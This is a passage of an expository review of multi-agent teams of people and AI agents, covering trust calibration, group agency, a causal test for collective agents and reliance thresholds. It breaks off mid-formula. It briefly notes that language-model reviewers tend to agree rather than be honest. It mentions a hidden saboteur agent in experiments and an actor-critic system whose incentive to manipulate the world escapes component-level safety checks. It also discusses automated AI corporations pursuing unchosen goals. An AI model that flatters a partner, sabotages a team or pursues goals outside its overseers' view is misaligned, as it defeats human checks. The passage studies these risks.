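# Multi-agent teams as intelligent systems and the calibration of trust among their members

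## Agents, teams and calibrated trust

A multi-agent team is a group of people, AI systems or both whose members depend on one another's work and serve a common goal. Researchers study when such a team can act intelligently as a unit and how far its members should rely on one another. These questions are connected because a team can use its members' abilities only if it gives their contributions some weight. A team that overrates weak contributions or ignores strong ones will do worse than its members' abilities allow. *Trust calibration* is how closely one member's trust in another, or the reliance that follows from that trust, matches how well the other does its part.

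An *agent* is a person or an AI system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. An *AI agent* is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that acts over several steps and can use tools or exchange messages. In a small software team, for example, one AI agent might write a change to a program that handles payments, and a second might review the change and report any faults. A person, the release manager, would then read the report and decide whether to release the change to customers.

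Organisational researchers expect more of a team than a shared goal. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition in which members also have interdependent tasks and distinct roles, and interact socially within a larger organisation. The software team meets most of these conditions, though whether its two programs "interact socially" is open to doubt. The paper also discusses when a machine stops being a tool. A pilot sets an autopilot much as one presses a button in a lift, but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The autopilot does one rigid thing that the pilot can easily check, whereas the drone would have to judge situations for itself. By that test, a program that tidies the spacing of code is a tool, while a reviewer agent whose findings nobody can predict is closer to a teammate.

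Two yardsticks describe what a team adds. A team shows *weak synergy* when it does better than its average member, and *strong synergy* when it matches or beats its best member working alone. If one member would get 90% of cases right alone and another 70%, a joint score of 85% is weak synergy only, and whoever runs the team would do better to send everything to the stronger member. (Whether the team also counts as a single agent with a goal of its own is a separate matter, with its own formal theories.)

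*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports results for teams of four language models on a text-only version of HLE, a set of very hard exam questions. The members averaged 17.6% alone, while the teams scored 28% in one set-up and 36% in another, which is clear weak synergy. For strong synergy, this part of the paper uses a stricter standard than usual. The team must beat the share of questions that at least one of its four members could answer alone, which was 47.5%. A single member may not have scored that high, but the gap implies that on roughly a tenth of the questions or more, some member could answer correctly alone and the team did not.

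### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor them. In this sense, the release manager trusts the reviewer agent when the manager is willing to release a change based on the agent's report.

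Much of their paper distinguishes trust from related concepts such as cooperation and predictability. People cooperate with colleagues they distrust if a powerful boss would punish any double-dealing, because the threat removes most of the risk. Predictability also differs from trust. A superior who always punishes people for bringing bad news is perfectly predictable, so nobody risks bringing any. Likewise, a reviewer agent that misses every security hole is predictable, but relying on it for security would be foolish.

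*Trustworthiness* is a quality of the person or agent being trusted. Mayer and colleagues break it into ability (skill in a particular domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any profit) and integrity (holding to principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable). In their example, a potential mentor who is highly skilled and known to be honest may still have no attachment to the junior employee, and might use a confided mistake in whatever way helps the company most. A kind mentor without skill could damage the employee's career. In their model, trust depends on the *perceived* levels of these qualities, which can differ from the actual levels, and calibration concerns that difference.

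Ability applies easily to software, but benevolence and integrity do not. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of trust across several disciplines, offers equivalents for machines. People base trust in a machine on its *performance* (what it does and has done), its *process* (how it works) and its *purpose* (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within that intent). For the reviewer agent, these would be its record of catching faults, whether it runs the code or only reads it, and whether its makers built it to find security holes or to enforce a house style. The equivalents are imperfect, since a designer's intent is not goodwill on the machine's part, but the release manager can use them to decide what to look into.

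Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is a behaviour. Reliance also depends on workload, time pressure, confidence in one's own skill, and the effort of using the machine. A tired manager may sign off on a report despite doubting it. Another may think the reviewer agent is excellent but reread every line because company rules require it. Anyone who looked only at the sign-offs would misjudge both managers' trust, so researchers use questionnaires as well as numerical measures of reliance.

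### What it means for trust to fit

Lee and See graph a person's trust, on the vertical axis, against a machine's capability. Trust is well *calibrated* on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, and points below it represent what Lee and See call distrust and later writers often call under-trust.

Trust that lies on the diagonal matches capability on average, but it can still be useless in a particular case. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. If a release manager correctly believes that the reviewer agent is right nine times in ten, but feels equally sure of every report, the manager's trust has good calibration and no resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of the agent or particular times. The manager's trust has high functional specificity if it is strong for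 arithmetic errors but weak for faults that appear only when two processes run at once. It has high temporal specificity if it changes when the agent's capability does, for instance after the supplier swaps in a new model.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two behaviours that go with poorly calibrated trust. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which shows up as failures to monitor and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

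Suppose ten of every hundred changes the software team makes contain a serious fault, and the reviewer agent flags eight of those ten, along with five of the ninety sound ones. It passes the other 87, two of which are faulty. A manager who ships whatever the agent passes releases two faulty changes per hundred reviewed. A manager who rereads all 87, at an hour each, spends 87 hours to catch the two (assuming the rereading never misses a fault). Rereading is worthwhile only if a fault that reaches customers costs more than about 44 hours of the manager's time. A fault in an internal dashboard may well cost less, in which case rereading everything is disuse. A fault in the payments program probably costs far more, in which case shipping changes unread is misuse. The agent and its record are the same in both cases, so the right amount of reliance depends on the stakes as well as on the agent's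 capability.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse typically results from false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the problem is. If only one change in a hundred is faulty, and the reviewer agent's detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before, about seven of every eight flags will be false. A manager who sees this will start to ignore the flags, including the correct one. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate work without considering what is left for the human. A firm would be doing this if it let the writing agent produce three hundred changes a day for one person to approve, and the workload would push that person towards misuse whatever their attitude.

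More trust is therefore not always better. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a language model for a literature review and risks citing papers that do not exist. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that most work has nevertheless sought to raise trust or repair it after a failure, and that few researchers have studied how to lower it when it is too high.

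Calibrated trust does not guarantee a good result either. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports conflicting findings on whether it improves performance, and draws on work that explains some of the conflict. Calibration makes no difference where a person and a machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. For example, a manager who overlooks exactly the same faults as the reviewer agent gains nothing by knowing when to doubt it. It can also be right to rely on a machine that does a job worse than the person would, if that frees the person for something more important. Calibration also takes effort, which Tielman and colleagues suspect some teams would do better to spend elsewhere.

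Trust calibration is different from *confidence calibration*, a term from statistics and machine learning. A system's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it marks as 80% sure are right. This compares the system's own statements with the facts and involves no second party. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. The reviewer agent's percentages might be well calibrated while the release manager ignores them. Or the agent might mark nearly everything 95% sure and be right 70% of the time, while a manager who has learned this discounts its reports accordingly, so that trust is calibrated and confidence is not. Well-calibrated percentages do help with resolution, since the manager can use them to judge which reports to doubt.

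### From radar screens to agents that check agents

Researchers were asking how far operators should trust automation well before anyone put software agents into teams. *Calibrating trust to integrate intelligent agents into human teams* (Sycara, Lewis and colleagues, 1998) is an early landmark in the study of that question in teams. Its test bed, TANDEM, simulated the mental demands of the command centre on a missile cruiser. Participants selected a contact on a radar display and had to decide whether it was an aircraft, ship or submarine, civilian or military, and peaceful or hostile. They then shot it or cleared it, against the clock. In the team version, a participant at a different station made each of the three judgements. Each judgement depended on five readings, of which the participant could call up only three and had to get the other two from teammates.

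*Agent Roles in Human Teams*, by Lewis, Sycara and Payne, describes one experiment in which a software agent helped a single operator judge whether a target was an aircraft, ship or submarine. Some of the agent's information was wrong. The agent presented its help as a list of readings, as a table of categorised values, or as an "oracle" that named the type of target and gave a degree of certainty. Operators did best with the oracle, even though the list and the table allowed closer monitoring. With the oracle, they also did best at judging whether the target was civilian or military, where the agent gave no help, perhaps because the oracle left them more attention to spare.

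In the 1998 abstract, Sycara and colleagues instead credit "the most transparent presentation" with both the best performance and the greatest reliance on the agent. If transparent means easy to check, the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Either way, people who rely more on an agent that is usually right should score better, so these results do not show that people relied on the agent less when it was wrong. In a further study, with three-person teams, an agent appeared to help more when it passed readings to whichever teammate needed them, or showed who had access to what, than when it supported each person separately.

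In those experiments, people had to decide how much to trust. In the software team, the reviewer agent must also decide how much of the writing agent's work to accept without checking, perhaps hundreds of times before the release manager sees anything. Chen (2026) writes in *Trust Between AI Agents* that an agent that never trusts its partners wastes resources on settled questions and may never act, while one that trusts too easily lets failures spread. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams to networks of computers that work on one job by exchanging messages, where any machine may fail and none sees the whole. Agents in a team can check each other's work, but the same paper warns that language models often tend to be agreeable rather than honest, and a reviewer that tends to agree with the writer is a poor check on it.

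In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), AI agents negotiated repeatedly in groups that contained a hidden saboteur. Agents that kept trust estimates of one another could identify the saboteur within a few games, but reliable estimates did not consistently lead to better agreements. Machines seem to show a gap between attitude and behaviour similar to the one Lee and See describe in people.

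### Whether machines can trust

Some researchers object to using the word "trust" for machines. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to relationships with a party "perceived to act and react with volition", which makes it doubtful that the definition covers trust in a machine. Describing a machine as trusting others stretches the term further. Tielman and colleagues report that some researchers regard trust as purely human and would have developers speak of expectation or reliability instead. A more practical concern is that people may not want a machine to class them as untrustworthy. One compromise is the term *artificial trust*, which covers any internal estimate of a partner that shapes an artificial agent's choices, without implying that the estimate resembles human trust.

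Liu (2026) takes the objection furthest in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*. Liu argues that human organisations run partly on trust, identity and moral accountability, while groups of AI agents run instead on prompts, memory, fixed message formats, permissions and validators (programs that test an output against rules). A reviewer agent has no professional standing to uphold; its role, its prompt and a validation rule lead it to review. In designing a software team, someone who thinks of the agents as colleagues might try to improve their relationship, whereas Liu would ask what evidence the writing agent passes to the reviewer with the code, and what is lost in the transfer.

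Chen keeps the word "trust" but defines it narrowly, as an observable reduction in how much an agent checks a partner because of that partner's record, when checking has a drawback and a mistake would be worse. Chen makes no claim about inner beliefs. Models given the same prompt but no summary of earlier games checked a reliable partner far more than models that had one, so Chen argues that the restraint depends on history and not on a standing instruction. Liu could answer that a stored summary is memory, and therefore part of the mechanism. That seems right, but it does not count against Chen, who measures only behaviour. Liu's thesis concerns what produces that behaviour, and an agent's checking can vary with a partner's record, to the team's disadvantage, whatever the mechanism.

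From here on, a machine's "trust" means, in Chen's sense, its observable reliance on a partner under risk. The term implies nothing about what the machine believes or feels.

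## Theories of when a group counts as one intelligent agent

Whether a team is an intelligent agent depends on whether it has goals that it pursues as a unit (agency) and how well it reaches them across many different settings (intelligence). A group can have one without much of the other. A firm that single-mindedly pursues profit but loses money everywhere outside its home town is an agent of low intelligence. The average of a thousand strangers' guesses at the weight of an ox may be very accurate, but the strangers are not an agent because they have no common aim.

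### Scoring an agent across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) sought a definition of intelligence that would cover people, animals and machines. They condensed informal definitions, mostly from psychologists, into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward (a number from 0 to 1), the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent always seeks reward, but what earns reward depends on the environment, so the same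 framework can describe playing a coin game, playing chess or running a warehouse.

An agent's score is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action after each possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\mu$ is one environment, described by how likely it is to return each observation and reward.
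- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for far more than complex ones.

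Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest descriptions of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A team that scored 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one would have a weighted total of about 0.116. A team that scored 0.5 and 1.0 would total only about 0.094, although its plain average is much higher (0.75 against 0.5). Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low total under this weighting because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. A crude program that tabulates which actions have led to reward therefore ranks above it.

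Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, grants that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of a system's usefulness in ours. It adds that counting only tasks of human interest brings in strong assumptions of its own. The worry about averaging over all computable worlds seems fair for teams, since nobody would choose a surgical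 team for its results in very simple environments that it will never meet.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so any real test can only approximate the score. Psychologists who study human groups instead look for a statistical factor behind results on a varied set of tasks.

The definition places no limits on an agent's inner workings, which is its most useful feature for groups. A committee can take the place of $\pi$ as easily as a brain can, but so can a set of strangers whose actions somebody has decided to lump together. The formula can score a group once an analyst has decided what to include in it, but it doesn't determine whether that group is an agent.

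### Four accounts of group agency

On the *behavioural* account, a group counts as one agent when treating it as one helps to predict what happens. The account goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett calls anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" an intentional system. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that a human being or a complex animal passes this test, while a volcano fails because physics predicts its behaviour better.

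Many organisations also seem to qualify as agents. Economists model firms as profit maximisers, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. A sceptic might object that this is only a manner of speaking, and that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for a statement about its managers or shareholders. List replies that if science cannot explain an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one, just as we have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields because they are indispensable to physics. The argument does not extend to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because treating them as a single agent does not help explain what they do.

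List also says that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. The software team in the previous section might meet these conditions by having a shared record of known faults, a release target and permission to change the code.

The *functional* account looks at what goes on inside the group. In the 1990s the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how an airline crew keeps track of the speeds at which it must change the wing settings during a landing. The crew looks up the speeds for the aircraft's weight on a card and marks them with small sliding markers on the rim of the airspeed dial. A pilot then only has to see where the needle is relative to a marker, so no one has to remember the speeds the whole time. Hutchins treated the whole cockpit, both crew and instruments, as the system that remembers,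 an approach known as *distributed cognition*.

COHUMAIN, a recent framework for teams of people and machines by Gupta and colleagues, generalises the idea. In this framework, any intelligent system, whether biological, technological or mixed, must perform certain functions of memory, attention and reasoning. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, apply it to networks of people and AI agents and extend each function to cover exchanges between members. One failure they mention is a clinical team that is wrong about which member, human or machine, is responsible for which judgement, and so develops blind spots in its diagnoses. This can happen even when each member remembers and reasons well on its own.

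This account helps people work out why a team is failing. It also fits Legg and Hutter's measure surprisingly well, even though that measure does not depend on an agent's inner workings. One of their test environments gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The crude tabulating program cannot exploit this because it keeps no record of its last action, whereas a version with a slightly longer memory can. Their definition of intelligence does not include memory, but agents without it lose reward. The functional account does not supply the goal. Hemmatian and colleagues define collective cognition as a network's capacity to pursue, as a unit, the goal for which it was assembled, so the goal comes from whoever assembled the network.

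Some philosophers think that both accounts miss what makes an action *shared*. John Searle compares people in a park who run to the same shelter when it starts to rain with dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle locates the difference in their intentions, which have the form "we are doing this" rather than just "I am doing this". Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of each person's own intentions and knowledge. Two people paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, each means to fit their own plans to the other's, and both know all this. The theory explains why joint work can continue when something unexpected happens. A painter who runs out of paint can expect help from a partner, but not from a stranger who happens to be painting the other wall.

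A behaviourist can answer that the dancers and the runners would behave differently in some circumstances. If a fallen tree blocked one dancer's path, the others might adjust, whereas the runners would just keep running. List raises a different objection, that workers on strike, or villagers who build something for common use, may share intentions without forming an agent over and above themselves. Joint action may contribute to group agency but is not enough for it. It may not be necessary either, since on List and Pettit's theory a group can be an agent even if its members lack shared beliefs or desires.

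The last position is that only individuals act. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, sets List and Pettit's theory of group agency against an account in which individuals synchronise their intentions, drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on the evolution of human morality. The basic argument for individualism is that it posits fewer agents. A firm without its members could not sign a contract, so a full account of what each member did, and why, would seem to leave nothing for the firm to explain. Individualism also guards against misplaced blame, because blaming a people as a whole includes blaming its dissidents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) uses the question of German collective guilt for Nazi-era crimes as a standard example of collective moral agency.

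### When a group's judgement departs from its members'

A simple individualist might say that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show why this cannot be right in general. Their starting point is a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. A court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. Three judges vote as follows:

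| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, while denying that the defendant is liable. The defendant therefore wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. A group that follows its members' majority on every question risks contradicting itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule the majority.

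In a more extreme case of theirs, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition has a majority of two to one. If the group reasons from its majority views on these conditions, it will adopt a plan that every member rejects.

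List and Pettit prove more generally that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements on connected questions if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, based only on the votes on that question. Majority voting meets all three conditions. The questions can also arise at different times. A political party may vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then find in September that these decisions bear on whether to cut spending elsewhere.

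A group can avoid inconsistent judgments by giving some members more weight on certain questions. The court might let the judge who knows most about contracts decide whether a contract existed, let another judge decide whether it was breached, and derive the verdict from their two answers. The result is always consistent, but its quality depends on whether the court has correctly identified who is reliable on each question, which is the problem of calibrated trust.

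The dilemma refutes the simple version of individualism, on which the group's view is just the majority's view. A more careful individualist can reply that the result is still determined by the members' votes and a procedure that individuals chose. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes an empirical test of this dispute using the US Supreme Court. In some cases a majority of the justices supports the rationale for a decision while only a minority supports a premise stated for it. If later courts give the two equal weight as precedent, that would suggest that the Court has a mind of its own, while giving more weight to what the majority supported would suggest that the Court's views reduce to those of its members. Either result would concern the group's judgements, but an agent must also act on its judgements in pursuit of a goal.

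### A formal test for collective agents

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) express the behavioural account mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They ask when a model with one agent can replace a model with several.

The paper starts with a *causal game*, a diagram of each participant's decisions and payoffs and any chance events, with arrows for causal influence. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that generates its value. A decision's mechanism is a policy, which turns what the decision-maker observes into a choice. An analyst can intervene on a mechanism, for instance by changing the payoffs, and see which policies change in response. A decision-maker counts as an agent with a certain goal if, whatever the other mechanisms are, its policy is one that a rational pursuer of that goal would adopt. The paper's main standard of rationality is *best response*,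 which means choosing the policy with the highest expected payoff, given what everyone else is doing.

The analyst then constructs an *abstraction*, which consists of a simpler, high-level model and a translation. The translation specifies which low-level variables each high-level variable stands for, and how to convert their values and any interventions on them. The analyst can predict the effect of an intervention either by making the change at the low level, letting the members respond and translating the outcome upwards, or by translating the change first and letting the high-level model respond. The abstraction is valid if both methods always give the same prediction. A group is a collective agent when a single agent can replace it in a valid high-level model.

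Their main example is the *actor-critic* method, a common design for AI systems that learn from reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its objective is to minimize its prediction error. The actor chooses the action with the highest *predicted* reward. Together they behave as if their objective were the actual reward, although neither part has that objective.

As an invented example, suppose that pressing a green button leads to a warm room nine times in ten and a cold room otherwise, while pressing a red button does the reverse. A warm room gives a reward with probability 0.8 and a cold room with probability 0.2. The critic predicts a reward probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for green and 0.26 for red, so the actor presses green. If the two rooms' reward probabilities are swapped, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor presses red. A single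 agent seeking only reward would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the probabilities, setting aside how ties are broken, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction.

This solves a puzzle about incentives. An established method for reading incentives off such diagrams implies that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to manipulate the state of the world (here, the temperature of the room), although the whole system clearly does. Other researchers had suggested drawing the pair as one agent but had not justified it. A safety check that looks only at each component's incentives could miss an incentive of the whole system. The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are as good as they can be. The actor depends completely on the critic, so with a bad critic the pair would no longer act like a single agent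 seeking reward.

A shared goal is not enough to make a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that receive identical payoffs: 2 if both choose option B, 1 if both choose option A, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick B twice. But if both agents are currently choosing A, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay at A if each chooses the best response to the other's current choice. The one-agent model predicts only the better outcome, so it is not a valid abstraction here. It becomes valid if each agent correctly expects the other to adapt to its choice and chooses accordingly.

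### The constant goal and the fixed policy

An old objection to behavioural tests is that they count everything as an agent. If a stone is assigned a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, then whatever it does is optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues concede that every variable in a causal game is an agent if its goal is constant. They say such a model makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that responds differently to the same observations in at least two sets of circumstances, which excludes the stone.

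Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Suppose a committee adopted a new policy at random every time the tax rules changed. It would be responding to its circumstances, and if its goal were constant, rating every outcome the same, none of its policies would be a mistake. The committee would therefore count as a non-trivial agent. Only an informal requirement excludes it, namely that the goal attributed to a group should help to predict what the group does. Dennett set the same requirement with the phrase "usefully and voluminously", but it has not yet been made precise here.

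Non-triviality does allow the paper to prove a negative result. Suppose that:

- the high-level model is a valid abstraction, and some change to the members could bring about every situation it describes;
- the translation loses none of the information on which the group's decision depends;
- each member's policy is fixed, so that it stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

Then the group is not a non-trivial agent. Each situation in the high-level model results from some change at the low level, and the members follow the same policies in every situation. The group therefore responds to the same observations in the same way in all of them.

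The result does not show that language models must be retrained before a team of them can become a collective agent. A fixed policy can still produce different actions in different circumstances, as when a thermostat turns the heating on and off. Similarly, a language model whose parameters never change can behave differently when its instructions state that the payoffs have changed. Whether this counts as a new observation under an old policy or as a change of policy depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. The result is safest to apply to simple components that cannot detect a change in their circumstances at all.

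### Countries as agents in a simulation

Real groups will rarely fit a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a group fits one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and suffer from the world total. A citizen's payoff is $aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$, where $q$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the world total, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers then reduced citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

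The full model computes an equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens. The high-level model has five agents, one for each country, with payoffs of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into a change in each country's preferences, then tested the predictions on 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention levels. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

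| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and each country then picks the level that maximises its citizens' total payoff. This total has exactly the form assumed for the country's payoff, so the countries are agents by construction, and the good result shows only that the method works. Median voting is more interesting because a country ruled by its median vote acts very nearly like a single agent with a payoff of this form, although nothing guarantees that it will.

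Under the random-dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the whole country. Each draw gives the country a coherent goal, the dictator's, but the next draw brings a different one. Jørgensen and colleagues take the failure to show how hard it is to learn a translation for this rule. A natural explanation is that the country has no lasting goal to find.

The baseline is weak, however, because it ignores the intervention entirely. Beating it shows that the agent model tracks the effects of interventions, but not that it does better than an agent-free model with the same data, such as a network that predicts pollution directly from citizens' preferences. List's argument needs this stronger comparison because agency has to be indispensable to the explanation, not merely compatible with good predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they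 put simplicity ahead of realism.

### What a behavioural test leaves out

Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. They deliberately treat the group as a black box, so their test cannot distinguish members who share a plan from members whose private incentives happen to produce the same behaviour. Information-theoretic tests of AI groups try to detect coordination among the members more directly. The difference can matter to someone who relies on the group, because a valid abstraction covers only the interventions for which the analyst has supplied a translation. Under other interventions, the two kinds of group may quickly begin to behave differently.

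The framework also describes equilibria, in which each agent's policy already suits the others. The models do not naturally capture AI agents that learn at the same time, which can keep adapting to one another's strategies in cycles without settling. Passing the test also does not make a group responsible for what it does. List distinguishes intentional agency from moral agency, which is more demanding, and treats the capacity for normative reasoning as something beyond having goals and acting on them.

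Finally, the test does not measure ability. The actor-critic pair in the example counts as an agent, but it makes only one choice between two actions, which takes little intelligence.

### Whether many AI systems could form a more capable whole

Genewein and colleagues consider how AI might advance from roughly the general ability of a median person to *superintelligence*. They use that term for a system that reliably outdoes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem. In one route they describe, many systems of human-level ability could combine into "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members.

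A research institution can solve problems that no single polymath could, because it divides the work among specialists. AI systems could do the same, and they have advantages that people lack. An operator can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned. Copies can exchange information very quickly, whereas human organisations need layers of management partly because people communicate slowly. An AI chief executive could come close to talking to every employee. Coordination might also arise unplanned, through markets in which AI agents buy and sell services.

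An automated corporation might have goals and pursue them well. A market can allocate resources better than any of its participants could, even though it has no goals, so a group can be more capable than its members without being a more capable *agent*. The corporation is the more troubling case for someone worried about AI systems with goals that nobody chose. Tests like that of Jørgensen and colleagues are meant to detect such cases.

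The precedent may not carry over fully, either. Genewein and colleagues write that human groups gain from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialisation brings, while today's groups of AI agents often gain only from working in parallel. They leave open how much synergy, if any, a group of near-identical language models can produce. Teams can also waste the ability they have, as the four-model teams in the previous section did on hard exam questions.

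A further difficulty is that groups use more resources. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose to judge a group of AI agents by the ratio

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}$$

where $\Phi_M$ is the group's performance and $\Phi_S$ is the best that a single agent can achieve with the same total budget, for example of computation. Suppose that one agent solves 40% of a set of problems and a team of five solves 60%. If the single agent also reaches 60% when it may use five times as much computation, then $\Gamma$ is 1 and the collaboration itself has added nothing. Only a ratio above 1 counts as a gain from working together.

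How much this matters depends on the question. Legg and Hutter's score does not adjust for the resources a system uses, and someone who fears or hopes for what a million coordinated AI systems could do has no reason to adjust for them either. A group may be the only way to reach a given level of ability if a single system could not use the extra computation, or if the work has to happen in many places at once. But the claim that organisation *itself* produces intelligence requires a ratio above 1. Adding members also gives a group more sources of error for the others to accept, along with more potential contributors. Genewein and colleagues list protecting such groups from cascades of persuasion and from members that spread false information as an unsolved problem.

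## Theories of how much one team member should rely on another

A team member who receives a partner's work can use it as it stands or check it first. Checking takes time or money, and skipping the check lets some errors through. Most theories therefore treat reliance as a decision under uncertainty and compare the average loss from each choice.

### When to accept unchecked work

Suppose that a partner is right with probability $p$, that an uncaught error costs $L$, and that a check costs $c$ and never misses an error. Accepting the work unchecked costs $(1-p)L$ on average, while checking it costs $c$. Accepting is cheaper when

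$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a check takes one hour, the threshold is 0.80 for an error that loses the team 5 hours and 0.95 for one that loses it 20. A release manager who thinks the reviewer agent is right 90% of the time should accept its reports on the internal dashboard, where the lower threshold applies, and check those on the payments program, where the higher one does. The same rule gives the 44-hour break-even point in the earlier software example, where $c$ is one hour and $p$ is 85/87.

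Chow's rule (1970) is a statistical version of this for a program that sorts cases into classes and may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that above this threshold, a true figure of 88% or 96% leads to the same decision. Trust likewise has to be accurate near the threshold but can be rough elsewhere.

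The benefit of a partner also depends on how long it takes to check the partner's work compared with doing it oneself. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, contrasts pulling figures out of documents with judgement-heavy work. Pulling out figures is slow and checking them is quick, so a tool saves time even if someone reviews everything it produces. In judgement-heavy work, checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching one, so reviewing every answer uses up the time saved.

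Long jobs raise the further problem of how often to check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a job of $n$ steps, each of which goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. A perfect checker inspects the work after every $k$ steps, at a cost of $c_v$ relative to one step, and sends back the whole segment if it finds an error. The expected cost is

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k + c_v)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

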